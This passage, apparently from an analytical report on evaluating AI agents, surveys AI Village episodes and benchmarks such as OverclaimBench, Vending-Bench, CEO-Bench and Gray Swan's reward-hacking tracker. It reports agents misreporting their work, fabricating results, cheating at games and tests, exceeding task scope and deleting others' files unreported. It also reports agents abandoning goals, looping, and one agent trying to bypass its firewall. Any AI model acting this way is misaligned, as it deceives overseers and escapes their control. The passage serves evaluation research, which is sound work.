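Agents also misreported their work to the people running the project, who could check it, unlike the strangers who received the agents' emails. In the summer of 2025, the Village agents devised a set of benchmark tests and tried to complete them. Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50, far more than it had. It reached that number by writing descriptions of documents instead of the documents themselves, and by building web pages whose buttons did nothing. It made a perfunctory attempt to test one of these pages, gave up, and then reported success and described features the page didn't have.

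Opus 4.1 later claimed to be winning at Mahjong, a game in which the player clears the board by matching tiles, but it never matched any. Sonnet 3.7 announced that it had programmed a controller for wheeled robots, but it had no robot and had run no tests. During the merchandise sales contest, it reported emails and advertising pages for its store until a fan wrote in to say that none of them existed.

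The same model could be honest about one task and not another. Sonnet 3.7 recognised when it was making no progress in the games contest. GPT-5 also reported its games truthfully, as far as the operators could tell, though it arrived too late for the benchmark tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro overstated its results as well, perhaps less than the others, but it more often made the opposite error, blaming software faults for its own misclicks. A measure of truthfulness that counts only exaggeration would miss these errors and make the model look more truthful than it was.

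These anecdotes come from agents that are old and weak by the standards of late 2026. More capable agents also overclaim, even though they have more real success to report. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested for this with OverclaimBench, which asks agents to review a collection of code or documents and compares the final report with the transcript. Across 12 frontier agents and five scenarios, the agent left some of the files unopened in two-thirds of the runs. In about four out of five of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. As a result, a little over half of all runs ended with a user who wrongly thought the review was complete.

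Every model that Smyth and colleagues tested overstated, in some runs, how many files it had read. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that overstated their coverage missed these defects almost twice as often as agents that touched every file. Letting agents delegate parts of the job to helper agents increased the number of files read, but the reports were still misleading, which suggests that completing the work and describing it accurately are separate skills.

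### When agents state an intent to fabricate

In late 2025, AI Village staff wrote that they had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each without noticing a "smoking gun", meaning an agent that states in its chain of thought that it will lie and then does so. At the end of the year, however, Tekofsky wrote that the project had reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intent to fabricate information and then did it. For instance, agents reported fake URLs or actions they had never taken.

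Both statements can be true of the same agents. The earlier one was based on what the staff happened to notice, and 64 in 109,000 is about one in 1,700. If the cases were scattered at random, someone who read a thousand summaries would have a better than even chance of finding none. Every claim of the form "we have never seen this model do that", including the favourable ones later in this section, may likewise have missed rare cases.

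The figure of 64 can't be used to estimate how often agents lie, since most of the summaries will have come from moments when the agent was clicking a button or reading a page and had nothing to lie about. It probably undercounts stated intent, because a summary can leave out the sentence that stated it. A model can also invent something without first writing that it is going to. None of the Claude emails about Heifer would have counted. Tekofsky doesn't break the figure down by model, so the review can't show whether Claude, GPT or Gemini agents did this most.

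The record of an agent's actions is better evidence of what it did than its chain of thought or its answers when questioned afterwards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating by five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. The institute also tried analysing the models' chains of thought, but neither method caught every case, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report on the same study.

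### Results an agent got by cheating

Sometimes an agent reports a real result that it obtained improperly. In the Village's chess tournament, the only wins by checkmate came from agents that let Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, choose their moves. DeepSeek-V3.2 won the tournament this way. The operators later wrote that only the Claude agents refused to do this. The operators also caught o3 cheating on a personality test in 2025 and GPT-5.5 cheating at the word-guessing game Wordle in 2026.

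An observer has to read how the agent produced its result and know the rules it was given, because the final score and the artefact aren't enough. An agent told only to win may treat a chess engine as one more tool. Gemini 3 Pro, given the goal of an empty inbox, archived every email at once. Whether such behaviour is cheating or just a poor reading of the request depends on what the operators asked for and whether the agent told them what it had done.

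AISI used a stricter definition, which counted going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules. The models had to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system by legitimate hacking. The models also searched the internet for ready-made answers, attacked systems that weren't targets and probed the testing software for leaks. GPT-5.4 attempted something of this kind in 67 of 475 tests, or 14.1%. The figure was 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The differences among the OpenAI models are small enough to be chance. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is harder to attribute to chance, at least on this type of task.

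### Cheating rates for newer models

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, has the widest recent comparison. Its benchmark measures how often agents doing ordinary tasks engage in reward hacking, which means getting a good score through a loophole instead of doing the job. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

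| Model version | Share of runs with cheating, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order among the lowest rates means little, but the gap between 4% and 50% is too large for any plausible error to explain. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

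A more serious doubt is whether the models behaved normally. In peralice's small experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less when the prompt mentioned a benchmark. If Fable 5.2 recognised Gray Swan's scenarios as tests, its 4.1% could be well below its rate in ordinary work. Models that are worse at recognising tests would not get this advantage.

Epoch AI tested only a few models but let them work for much longer, and it checked what they wrote about their results. It gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a new way of training language models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The target was SDPO, a recent human-designed method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved at most 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, and 15% after the researchers adjusted for how much slower it was. Fable 5's method gave no real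 improvement.

Both models nevertheless reported better numbers than this. When they stopped making progress, they reran nearly identical training and kept the best results. Because training results vary by chance, this makes a useless method look good. The best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true mean. The transcripts show that both models understood this effect. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns in passing, for some of the measures, while Sol's didn't mention them.

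This comes closer to stated intent than anything in the Heifer case, because the models wrote down that the procedure would inflate the score and then used it. But Owen and Bye leave open whether it was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. They also point out that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, so a checker who tested only the statements in them would have found little wrong. The write-ups described the new methods at length and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them, which is concealment in AgentDecept's terms.

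Newer models also gave misleading accounts of their work. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, a method it had probably seen in its training data. It searched the code it was given for the name "SDPO", but its write-up never mentioned the method. Claude Fable 5.1 tried SDPO, abandoned it, and presented as its main novelty a change that had contributed little to its score.

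### Whether the family labels survive

By late 2025, Village watchers had formed a rough impression of each model family: Claude agents exaggerated their achievements, OpenAI's agents strayed from their tasks and made things up, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was honest but discouraged. In 2026, however, the operators said that Gemini agents would casually make up data, that GPT agents had cheated from the start, and that nobody had caught a Claude agent cheating.

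The reversal for Gemini is the most striking, and good evidence supports the new label. AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* describes a study of bias in AI evaluators in which the model was supposed to rate 160 items. When GPT-5.5 questioned the ratings, Gemini admitted that it couldn't run the evaluations and had written a script to produce plausible ratings. In a games contest, it also discovered that it could automate a simple arithmetic program, and it claimed thousands of "completions". But this doesn't show that Gemini models became less honest, because the old label rested heavily on seven emails by a different version, which was already overstating its other work. Gray Swan's rates for Gemini models in late 2026 also vary too much for one description to cover, from 8.0% to 62.8%.

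The label for GPT agents fits the evidence less well. GPT-5.5, which cheated at Wordle, also caught the problem with Gemini's ratings. AI Digest's *GPT-5.5* describes it as the Village's auditor. It replaced a program that had been miscounting the group's entries in a shared project, spent days checking its own exaggerated claims about a first-aid guide, and warned that the visitor numbers for its puzzle site included its own test visits. (A Claude model wrote both of these profiles, and AI Digest warns that they may contain mistakes.) An agent can apparently cheat at a game and still report its work scrupulously, so a single honesty score would hide a difference that operators need to know about. Cheating by OpenAI models has also changed over time. In AISI's tests, published in July 2026, the three OpenAI models cheated more than the two from Anthropic, but in Gray Swan's December figures,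 newer OpenAI models cheated least of all.

Claude models have a clean record only in the Village. Fable 5 kept trying for lucky results in Epoch's experiment, two Claude models cheated in AISI's, and Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. The Village agents receive no reward for a high score and work in view of one another, which may make cheating less tempting or easier to catch.

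Letting agents see one another's work can also spread cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and more than 20,000 agents, who could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated, although they rarely did so when working alone. The effect persisted on new problems with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. An agent's teammates could therefore affect its behavior more than its developer does, and how often a model cheats in a group may be a poor guide to how often it cheats alone. Exposing a cheat to the group doesn't reliably stop others from cheating, since 34% of agents still cheated after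 an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw.

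## Telling persistence from looping and giving up

An agent can report its work truthfully and still make no progress. It may repeat an action that keeps failing, work on something nobody asked for, or stop. The final result usually doesn't show which happened. According to *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark in which agents run vending operations, some newer evaluations therefore also measure progress along the way, or trace gains and losses to particular actions.

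The table distinguishes four patterns with an invented example in which an agent has to sell T-shirts from an online shop, but its design upload keeps failing.

| Pattern | What the log shows | The T-shirt agent |
|---|---|---|
| Productive persistence | After a failure the agent changes something, and it gets closer to the goal or rules out a cause | Tries a smaller image, then another browser, and the upload works |
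| Looping | The same action or message recurs with the same result | Clicks "upload" 60 times |
| Drift to a substitute task | The agent does varied work, but little of it serves the assigned goal | Builds a spreadsheet comparing shirt colours |
| Premature abandonment | The agent stops, only waits, or declares the goal finished or hopeless while useful work remains | Announces that the shop has closed, with three days left |

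An observer can use the time since the agent last made progress to find where in the log to look. If the agent runs a shop, that point could be the day sales stop. From then on, many repeated actions with unchanged results indicate looping, and long idle periods indicate abandonment. Neither count reveals drift, because a drifting agent is busy and its actions vary. To find drift, someone has to judge what share of the actions serve the goal.

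Each of these counts can mislead. Waiting is correct when a delivery is on its way, and repeated failure can be part of good work. The number of failures matters less than whether the agent changed anything between them. AI Digest's *o3*, a profile of OpenAI's o3 in the AI Village, describes the model debugging an automated build through 17 failed runs until the build worked.

### How the first Vending-Bench runs broke down

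Agents showed all of these failures in the first version of Vending-Bench, from February 2025, often because of the same small mistake. Petersson reports five runs per model and scores them by net worth, the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. One human also played for five hours.

| Model version | Mean net worth | Worst run | Mean days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
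| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 (the whole run) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 |

(Gemini 2.0 Pro's mean and minimum are identical, which suggests that its row rests on a single run.)

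Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average but increased its net worth in only three of five runs, while o3-mini did so in four. In its best run, Sonnet kept to one routine throughout, checking its balance, recording the day's sales, ordering more stock and questioning the helper agent that filled the machine. It also noticed that it sold more at weekends. o3-mini was less steady and had stretches in which it only advanced the simulation to the next day.

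Most breakdowns began with a delivery. When an agent ordered stock, it received an email with the expected arrival date. On that date it told its helper to fill the machine first thing in the morning, but the goods sometimes arrived later in the day, so the helper reported an error. The agent could have recovered by checking again that afternoon, but it often looked for a larger problem instead.

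In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned the business. It wrongly believed that ten days without sales would end the simulation, searched for a support team that didn't exist, and sent a notice that the business was closing. When the $2 daily fee continued, it emailed the FBI to report "an ongoing automated cyber financial crime". When the scaffold prompted it to continue, it replied that the business was dead and the matter now belonged to law enforcement. It kept to this position for hundreds of messages, the last of which was empty.

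According to its messages, the agent had $476 left, which matches the net worth in Sonnet's worst run. That is more than GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Claude 3.5 Haiku had left on average, although GPT-4o sold something in every run and this agent sold nothing. An agent that gives up early also stops buying stock, so its balance can look respectable. Units sold and the date of the last sale show the problem much better.

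In Sonnet's second-shortest run, the agent had failed to stock the machine properly, but it blamed its poor sales on the location and drifted into researching permits and new sites. In its worst run, o3-mini began typing out the names of its tools instead of calling them. For about 1,300 messages, it did nothing but announce that it would now advance to the next day. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before the goods came, and then emailed the supplier every day with legal threats whose deadlines shrank from 30 days to one second. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its money.

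A model's most memorable breakdown is weak evidence of how it usually behaves, because each version had only five runs. Sonnet's five runs alone include one in which it ran the shop well, one in which it drifted and one in which it gave up.

A run can also recover after the model seems to have given up. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared at message 245 that its business had failed, and it was still doing nothing useful at message 972. An observer who stopped reading there would have recorded that it had given up for good. The model then began narrating its situation as a story, reread an old email about a delivery, noticed the date, and got the machine filled.

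### Whether a full context window caused the collapse

Each agent could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history, so it eventually lost access to older material. If that loss caused the breakdowns, sales should tend to stop soon after the memory filled. Petersson compared the day the memory filled with the day sales stopped for nine models and found a correlation of only 0.167.

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems because it depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling after 25 days, but its memory took 111 days to fill. The correlation among the other eight models is about 0.81. Even that correlation wouldn't prove that forgetting caused the collapse, since an agent that writes less per day might both fill its memory later and run its shop for longer.

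Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context window filled, and o3-mini for 34, so a full window didn't immediately stop either model. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its window filled, when it had not yet lost any information. GPT-4o mini did worse with a 60,000-token window than with a 30,000-token one. A full context window may have contributed to some of the later failures, but it can't explain them all.

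These models are now old, and newer ones rarely fail this way. Most versions on the late-2026 Vending-Bench 2 leaderboards end the simulated year with many times their starting cash, and the best stay active throughout. A low balance doesn't by itself show that an agent gave up. Claude Fable 5.2's poor result, for example, came at least partly from cautious buying and weak bargaining.

### Pauses and spreadsheets in the Village

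The AI Village has no sales figures to show when an agent stopped being useful, so its operators had to judge this for themselves. Tekofsky writes in *Season 1 Recap* that GPT-4o, an early case, paused itself on successive days in April 2025 for reasons the operators couldn't work out. On the 12th day they replaced it with GPT-4.1, which stayed active but dropped tasks it had taken on, wrote documents that nobody used and misreported what other agents were doing, until the operators told it to go to sleep.

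How fast an agent acts would not have revealed either problem. AI Digest's *GPT-4o* reports that the agent took 109 computer actions per active hour, more than the 96 of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later and far more capable model. The number of active hours is a better clue. GPT-4o had 18 in 12 days, when the Village was running for about two hours a day. Even active hours need checking against the chat, because the agent was following instructions during some pauses. On the first day, a human told GPT-4o to stop using its computer, and it did.

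o3 had the highest rate of the agents mentioned here, at 130 actions per hour, and it's the best-known example of drift. Tekofsky reports that o3 and GPT-5 neglected the goals they were given and worked on spreadsheets for weeks on end. In August 2025, o3 spent dozens of sessions scrolling through the version history of a Google spreadsheet to find an entry from a particular date. The panel kept jumping back to where it had been. o3 tried the mouse wheel, the scroll bar and the Page Down key, and carried on for days.

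This was both looping and drift. For part of that period, the assigned goal was to complete as many games as possible, but AI Digest's timeline shows o3 searching all week for the spreadsheet, which would not have helped it win any games. Someone who looked only for repeated actions might conclude that o3 needed a better way to scroll, and miss that it had drifted from its goal.

o3 could describe the habit well. When the operators had the agents give each other "therapy" in autumn 2025, it wrote that it was too quick to blame outside bugs instead of questioning its own approach. It asked its teammates to check whether anyone else could reproduce its problems. In its final days in November it was still struggling with files that wouldn't save and text that wouldn't copy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was similar. According to AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, it spent eight consecutive sessions, and later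 fifteen, failing to submit an answer file that it had already finished. "I've been stuck in a terrible loop," it wrote in February 2026. An agent's insight into a loop is therefore poor evidence that it will leave it.

Claude models wrote these profiles and can mistake a false success for perseverance. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.1* praises that agent for methodically finishing the Mahjong game, although the agent had never matched any tiles.

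### Early stopping, and the nudges that hide it

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stopped too soon. Kozobarich describes it struggling through short sessions full of technical faults, promising each time to make progress, and then quitting 80 minutes before the end of the day. The operators eventually added an automatic reminder to tell idle agents they still had time, and Sonnet 4.5 needed several before it went back to work.

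Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a reputation for stamina. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software*, reported the company's claim of significant advances in autonomous work. The headline figure of 30 hours, repeated in *Anthropic says its new AI model “maintained focus” for 30 hours*, was for multistep tasks. A model can work that long on some tasks and still give up early on others. In a coding task with tests, the agent can use the results to decide what to do next, but with a broken tool and a vague goal it has much less to go on. Anthropic's engineers had also seen Sonnet 4.5 finish early because it was nearing its context limit.

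Nudges complicate comparisons between versions because they can get an agent working again before an observer sees how long it would have stayed idle. In the first Vending-Bench, the scaffold told a model to continue whenever it replied without using a tool. In the Village, the operators stepped in during the summer of 2025 when agents seemed to have given up. A newer agent that never stays idle for long may be more persistent, or it may just get more nudges. The fairest measures would be the length of the first idle period before any nudge and the number of nudges the agent needs.

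By the end of 2025, Tekofsky saw clear improvement in newer models. Unlike o3, GPT-5.2 had not abandoned its goals to work on spreadsheets. But it had had about six weeks at most to develop the habit, because its predecessor, GPT-5.1, had joined only in mid-November. Claude Opus 4.5 worked at almost twice the pace of Claude Sonnet 3.7. It played 15 chess matches and built 18 exhibits for an online museum of the Village, while Sonnet 3.7 did eight of each.

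Opus 4.5 didn't always keep going, though. When the agents were later given the goal of surprising one another, it added 44 text fragments to a collection and then stopped for more than four hours. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* reports that this pause was 12.5 times as long as the previous record. Comparing a pause with earlier ones is more useful than setting a fixed time limit, since some agents normally work in bursts.

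### Why open-ended goals lack a signal for "done"

Agents working on software can often run a test to check whether they have finished. A goal such as "reduce global poverty" has no such test, so agents have to decide what counts as progress, and Kozobarich argues that they often choose the wrong signal.

Her main example is the Global Data Mosaic of August 2025. The agents had a few days' holiday and were about to get a new tool for asking humans to do physical tasks. They settled on a photo scavenger hunt. Within five minutes, the plan also included buried time capsules, a story passed between continents, environmental sensors, surveys of public infrastructure and a schedule that followed the sun across 24 time zones. o3 began a flowchart and planned an analytics dashboard. Each addition made sense given the earlier ones. For example, a hunt in many places needs location codes, and once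 there are codes and readings, a dashboard seems useful.

The project then got stuck on its entry form. AI Digest's *Holiday* recounts that o3 made a Google Form that only o3 could open. The agents tested four web addresses and concluded that Google's servers were at fault, though o3 had more likely been copying the wrong kind of link. Eventually a human found the right link, but most of the agents then found that they couldn't type in the form in their browser. Meanwhile, before anyone had sent any data, the others had written processing scripts and documentation, designed one dashboard and built another.

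When the operators switched on the new tool, one agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked for a picture of somebody's surroundings and received one of a garden. That single request produced the kind of material the others had spent two days preparing to collect. If the agents had agreed at the start that, say, ten photographs would be enough, they could have begun collecting them straight away.

This is harder to call drift than o3's spreadsheets, since nobody had assigned the agents a goal during the holiday. They can be judged fairly only by the aim they had set themselves. By that standard, their planning began as useful work and became a substitute for it, and no single step marks the change. The same thing can happen without a visual interface or a broken form. Kozobarich describes an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall in which agents wrote a constitution to guide their policy recommendations.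 It grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy.

Agents can also stop early when a task has no clear end point. Some declared a task complete without considering whether the result was good. Others stopped because another agent had announced that it was finishing for the day. In February 2026, an agent quoted in AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire* noticed that, for the second session in a row, it had set out to look for gaps in the group's projects but stopped after collecting preliminary data.

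Even an ongoing cost can be a weak signal to keep working. When Petersson removed the daily fee from the first Vending-Bench, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day.

### Newer agents repeat things that work

Older agents in the Village had looped by repeating actions that failed, but by 2026 newer ones could write a program to repeat an action that succeeded, whether or not anybody needed it. In a contest about quiz games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used automation to record 127,604 "completions", until an operator explained that repeating the same quizzes wasn't impressive. AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* reports that the model wrote 24 essays on coordination before lunch on its first day and had 52 by the next day. Tekofsky's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) reports that during the 2026 charity fundraiser, Claude Opus agents joined a small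 blogging site for AI agents and posted 187,270 of its 187,460 comments.

Standard measures of looping would miss much of this, because each comment is different, nothing returns an error, and the agent's output count rises all day. Observers can see the problem only if they ask what the output was for. The fundraiser brought in $510, compared with about $2,000 the year before, though Tekofsky mainly blames the loss of human visitors in the chat and fading novelty. She also found that GPT-5.4 no longer slept and looped as the older GPT models had, but had developed a new kind of busywork, repeatedly searching the Village's history. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, arrived in the last days, copied the other agents' spamming of message boards and then waited.

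Drift has become subtler too. From July to November 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5's goal was to gain as many Twitter followers as possible, and it went from 190 to 254. In August it noticed that it had been working on its Substack newsletter instead, which is closer to the assigned task than a spreadsheet is. AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 5* describes a related weakness in a newer model, which in November 2026 treated the number of pages it had published as if it were the goal.

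Idleness has also become harder to judge. Later that month, Sonnet 4.5 spent its sessions largely in "silent standby". The group was compiling a census of AI agents under a single leader, Claude Fable 5.2, and Sonnet 4.5 had no assignments. It could have looked for useful work, but that might have disrupted the others. An observer would need to know whether the leader wanted it to wait.

### Four radio stations that never sign off

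Andon Labs tested a goal with no end point by giving Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok a radio station each, with the same starting prompt and $20. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* reports that the agents chose the music and programmes, dealt with listeners, managed the money and had to find their own sponsors. They broadcast without human direction, and the results ranged from competent to "unhinged".

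The radio stations don't cleanly compare four model families because the versions changed. Andon Labs' *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026), published on 13 May, lists Claude Opus 4.7 as the host of the Claude station, Thinking Frequencies, but an earlier version, Claude Haiku 4.5, tried to quit on 4 March. "Claude tried to quit its radio station" therefore describes one version on one date, and there was only one Claude station.

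Time on air is also a poor measure of persistence here, because a station has to make money as well as play music. In *We let AIs run radio stations*, the company's co-founder, posting as lukaspetersson, called the agents' revenue "so far terrible". An agent could still be filling every hour with songs and talk months after giving up on sponsors. To tell whether it had given up or was trying and failing, an observer would have to count the sponsors it approached each week and check whether it changed its offer after a refusal.

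### Running a company down to no customers

Doing less over time can also be a good strategy. In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) had 16 models run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. Each model started with $1 million and no customers, and its score was its cash on the last day. Customers' wishes were hidden, competitors kept raising expectations, and a company that ran out of money was eliminated. At the start of each simulated week, the scaffold cleared the agent's history except for a memory file that the agent could edit.

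| Model version | Bankrupt runs (of 3) | Final cash in best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | $12.63 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | $11.31 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | $2.40 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 | $365,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | $75,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | $71,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | $44,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | $33,000 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | $0 |

Only the top three models ever finished with more than they started with, and in their best runs they managed their customer bases very differently. Fable 5 maintained a fairly small base into the final week and kept revising its plans. Opus 4.8 built a larger base early, became more passive once it had a cash reserve, and had no customers left by the middle of the simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol grew its base fastest, then gradually ran it down to zero by day 420.

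Some running down is rational, because the score ignores everything after day 500. Suppose a new customer costs $60 to attract and then brings in $1 of profit a day. Advertising for that customer pays off only if more than 60 days remain, so it should stop around day 440. Existing customers are worth keeping to the end as long as they pay more than it costs to serve them. But in CEO-Bench that cost can rise, because competitors keep improving and the company has to spend more on quality to keep them.

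Running down therefore looks like reasonable play for Sol, which finished within about 10% of Fable 5's cash despite having no customers for the last 80 days. Its rapid growth was the riskier choice, since its other two runs went bankrupt around day 190. All three runs used the same random seed, so the simulator drew its chance events from the same starting point, and much of the difference probably came from the agent's own decisions.

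Opus 4.8 is harder to defend. It had roughly half the simulation left and ended with less than a fifth of Fable 5's money. Its notes describe a shift from growth to harvesting, meaning taking what cash it could from the customers it had, so it hadn't lost track of the business. But it may not have had full control of the decline. A program it wrote on day 231 estimated that customers had cancelled all of one group of about 10,600 subscriptions due for renewal and 71% of another 3,300. It had detailed estimates of these losses and didn't rebuild. This is closer to premature abandonment than Sol's slow exit was, although rebuilding might also have bankrupted it.

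A simple program with fixed prices and a few spending rules made $15.76 million, more than any of the models. Chen and colleagues chose its settings by trying many combinations in the simulator, an advantage the agents didn't have. Still, its result shows that it was possible to make money without clever changes of strategy. An owner who wanted a working company on day 501 would also consider zero customers a failure, however much cash was in the bank. To test whether an agent lets customers go because the simulation is about to end, researchers could add the value of its remaining customers to the score and see whether it still does so.

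An agent can also survive a run and still do badly. Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 never went bankrupt, but even their best runs lost most of the starting money. Opus 4.7 settled early into cutting costs, waiting and protecting its cash, and finished its best run with 7% of its starting money. Chen and colleagues found that it also concentrated its actions on fewer tools than Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 did. Before an agent goes idle, a shrinking range of actions could be a warning that it is giving up on its goal.

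The scaffold affected persistence too. When Chen and colleagues ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and Sol in Codex, the coding tools made by each model's developer, both agents took far fewer turns per simulated day and made less money. The researchers suspect that the instructions built into those tools suit programming better than running a company. Someone who saw only those runs might have concluded that the models lacked persistence.

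## Recognising distress and belief in a hostile environment

Agents that keep failing sometimes produce distress-like output, meaning text that expresses despair, panic, self-reproach or a sense of persecution, whether or not the model feels anything. An observer should record what the agent does separately from what it writes, because an agent can write panicked text and keep working, or drop its goal with no sign of distress in its output.

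*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as controllers of a small wheeled office robot at Andon Labs. During early development, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 was controlling the robot, its battery ran low and its charging dock malfunctioned. The scaffold kept instructing the model to redock. After two failures, the model sensibly recommended that a person check the dock and its power supply. By what it called "loop 21", it was writing pages of mock error messages, including a claim that the system had "achieved consciousness and chosen chaos". It went on to write therapy notes for the robot and a musical about docking.

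Much of this reads as a parody of stories about malfunctioning machines, and one line comes from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The battery readings in the musical were still 19%, 14.11 volts and −0.91 amps, the same as after the second attempt, although the battery was supposed to be draining. Either very little time had passed, or the model had stopped checking the robot and was copying old figures. The log of its tool calls would show which. Andon Labs couldn't reproduce the episode with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capitals and emojis after each failed attempt to charge, but it wrote nothing like the monologue.

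Claude Sonnet 3.5 was at least right that the dock didn't work. In the AI Village, Gemini 2.5 Pro was mostly wrong about what was stopping it, and it believed its explanation on and off for a year.

### From misclicks to a manifesto

The trouble began with the merchandise contest, which opened on 26 June 2025. The operators later had Gemini 2.5 Pro write an account of the contest, *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, and added corrections. The agent reported that the "Publish" button didn't work, that a paint program opened whenever it tried to continue, and that it couldn't reach its own files. According to the operators, most of these "bugs" were its own misclicks and mistakes in filling out fields, though one fault in its terminal was real.

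On 9 July the agent published an online plea titled "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI". It had already emailed the operators' help desk but ignored the reply. The next day two of the operators found that the agent was misusing the tool that gives the coordinates of items on the screen, and they restarted its computer.

The agent was doing better than it believed, and an observer who judged its progress by the plea would have badly underestimated it. It wrote that it had only a day left to list its T-shirt, but its store had opened 13 days before the end and the shirt had gone on sale five days before the end. It also thought it had sold nothing and was surprised to learn of four sales. Tekofsky writes that it "tends to catastrophize" and spent two weeks convinced it was trapped.

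Over the following months, Gemini 2.5 Pro's complaints became systematic. Kozobarich and Horwitz's *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* (February 2026) describes the agent as a self-appointed "Bug Czar" that gave its failures names such as "The Schrodinger's Repository" and "the Paperclip-Labyrinth". It led the other agents in a week of debugging, during which they documented 26 bugs. On 9 December 2025, Binksmith told the agents that their problems were mainly user error. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted this, recorded the event in its memory as "The Great Misinterpretation", and wrote that the failures it had named were "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes".

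The pattern came back after this seemingly complete retraction. Kozobarich and Horwitz also describe a chess tournament in which the agent asked the help desk to fix "game-breaking bugs" on the last day. The staff told it to do its best with workarounds. It accused them of not taking its report seriously, quit the tournament, and appointed itself the historian of what it considered an injustice. Here the distress-like text came with a change in behaviour, since the agent stopped playing.

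By June 2026 the agent blamed the faults on an attacker. According to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, it wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" that claimed "irrefutable proof" of a "hostile, intelligent adversary operating through the system". Its assigned goal at the time involved playing text adventure games. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), which includes a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6, counts 58 reports of attacks in the week before the operators acted, and no official attempt at the agent's assigned game. The agent was instead trying to install Hyphanet, a censorship-resistant network, to publish the manifesto there.

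### The talk on 22 June 2026

In 2025 the operators had repaired the agent's computer and talked with it themselves. This time they asked all the other agents to help, and about fifteen turned up. The operators let these helpers take control of the agent's computer on request, and told them to stay true to what they thought was "logical and real".

Gemini 2.5 Pro searched for a program to help it take down its firewall, and the search worked. This might have suggested that there was no network blockade, but the agent concluded that the adversary was filtering by keyword and that a specific enough query could get past the filter.

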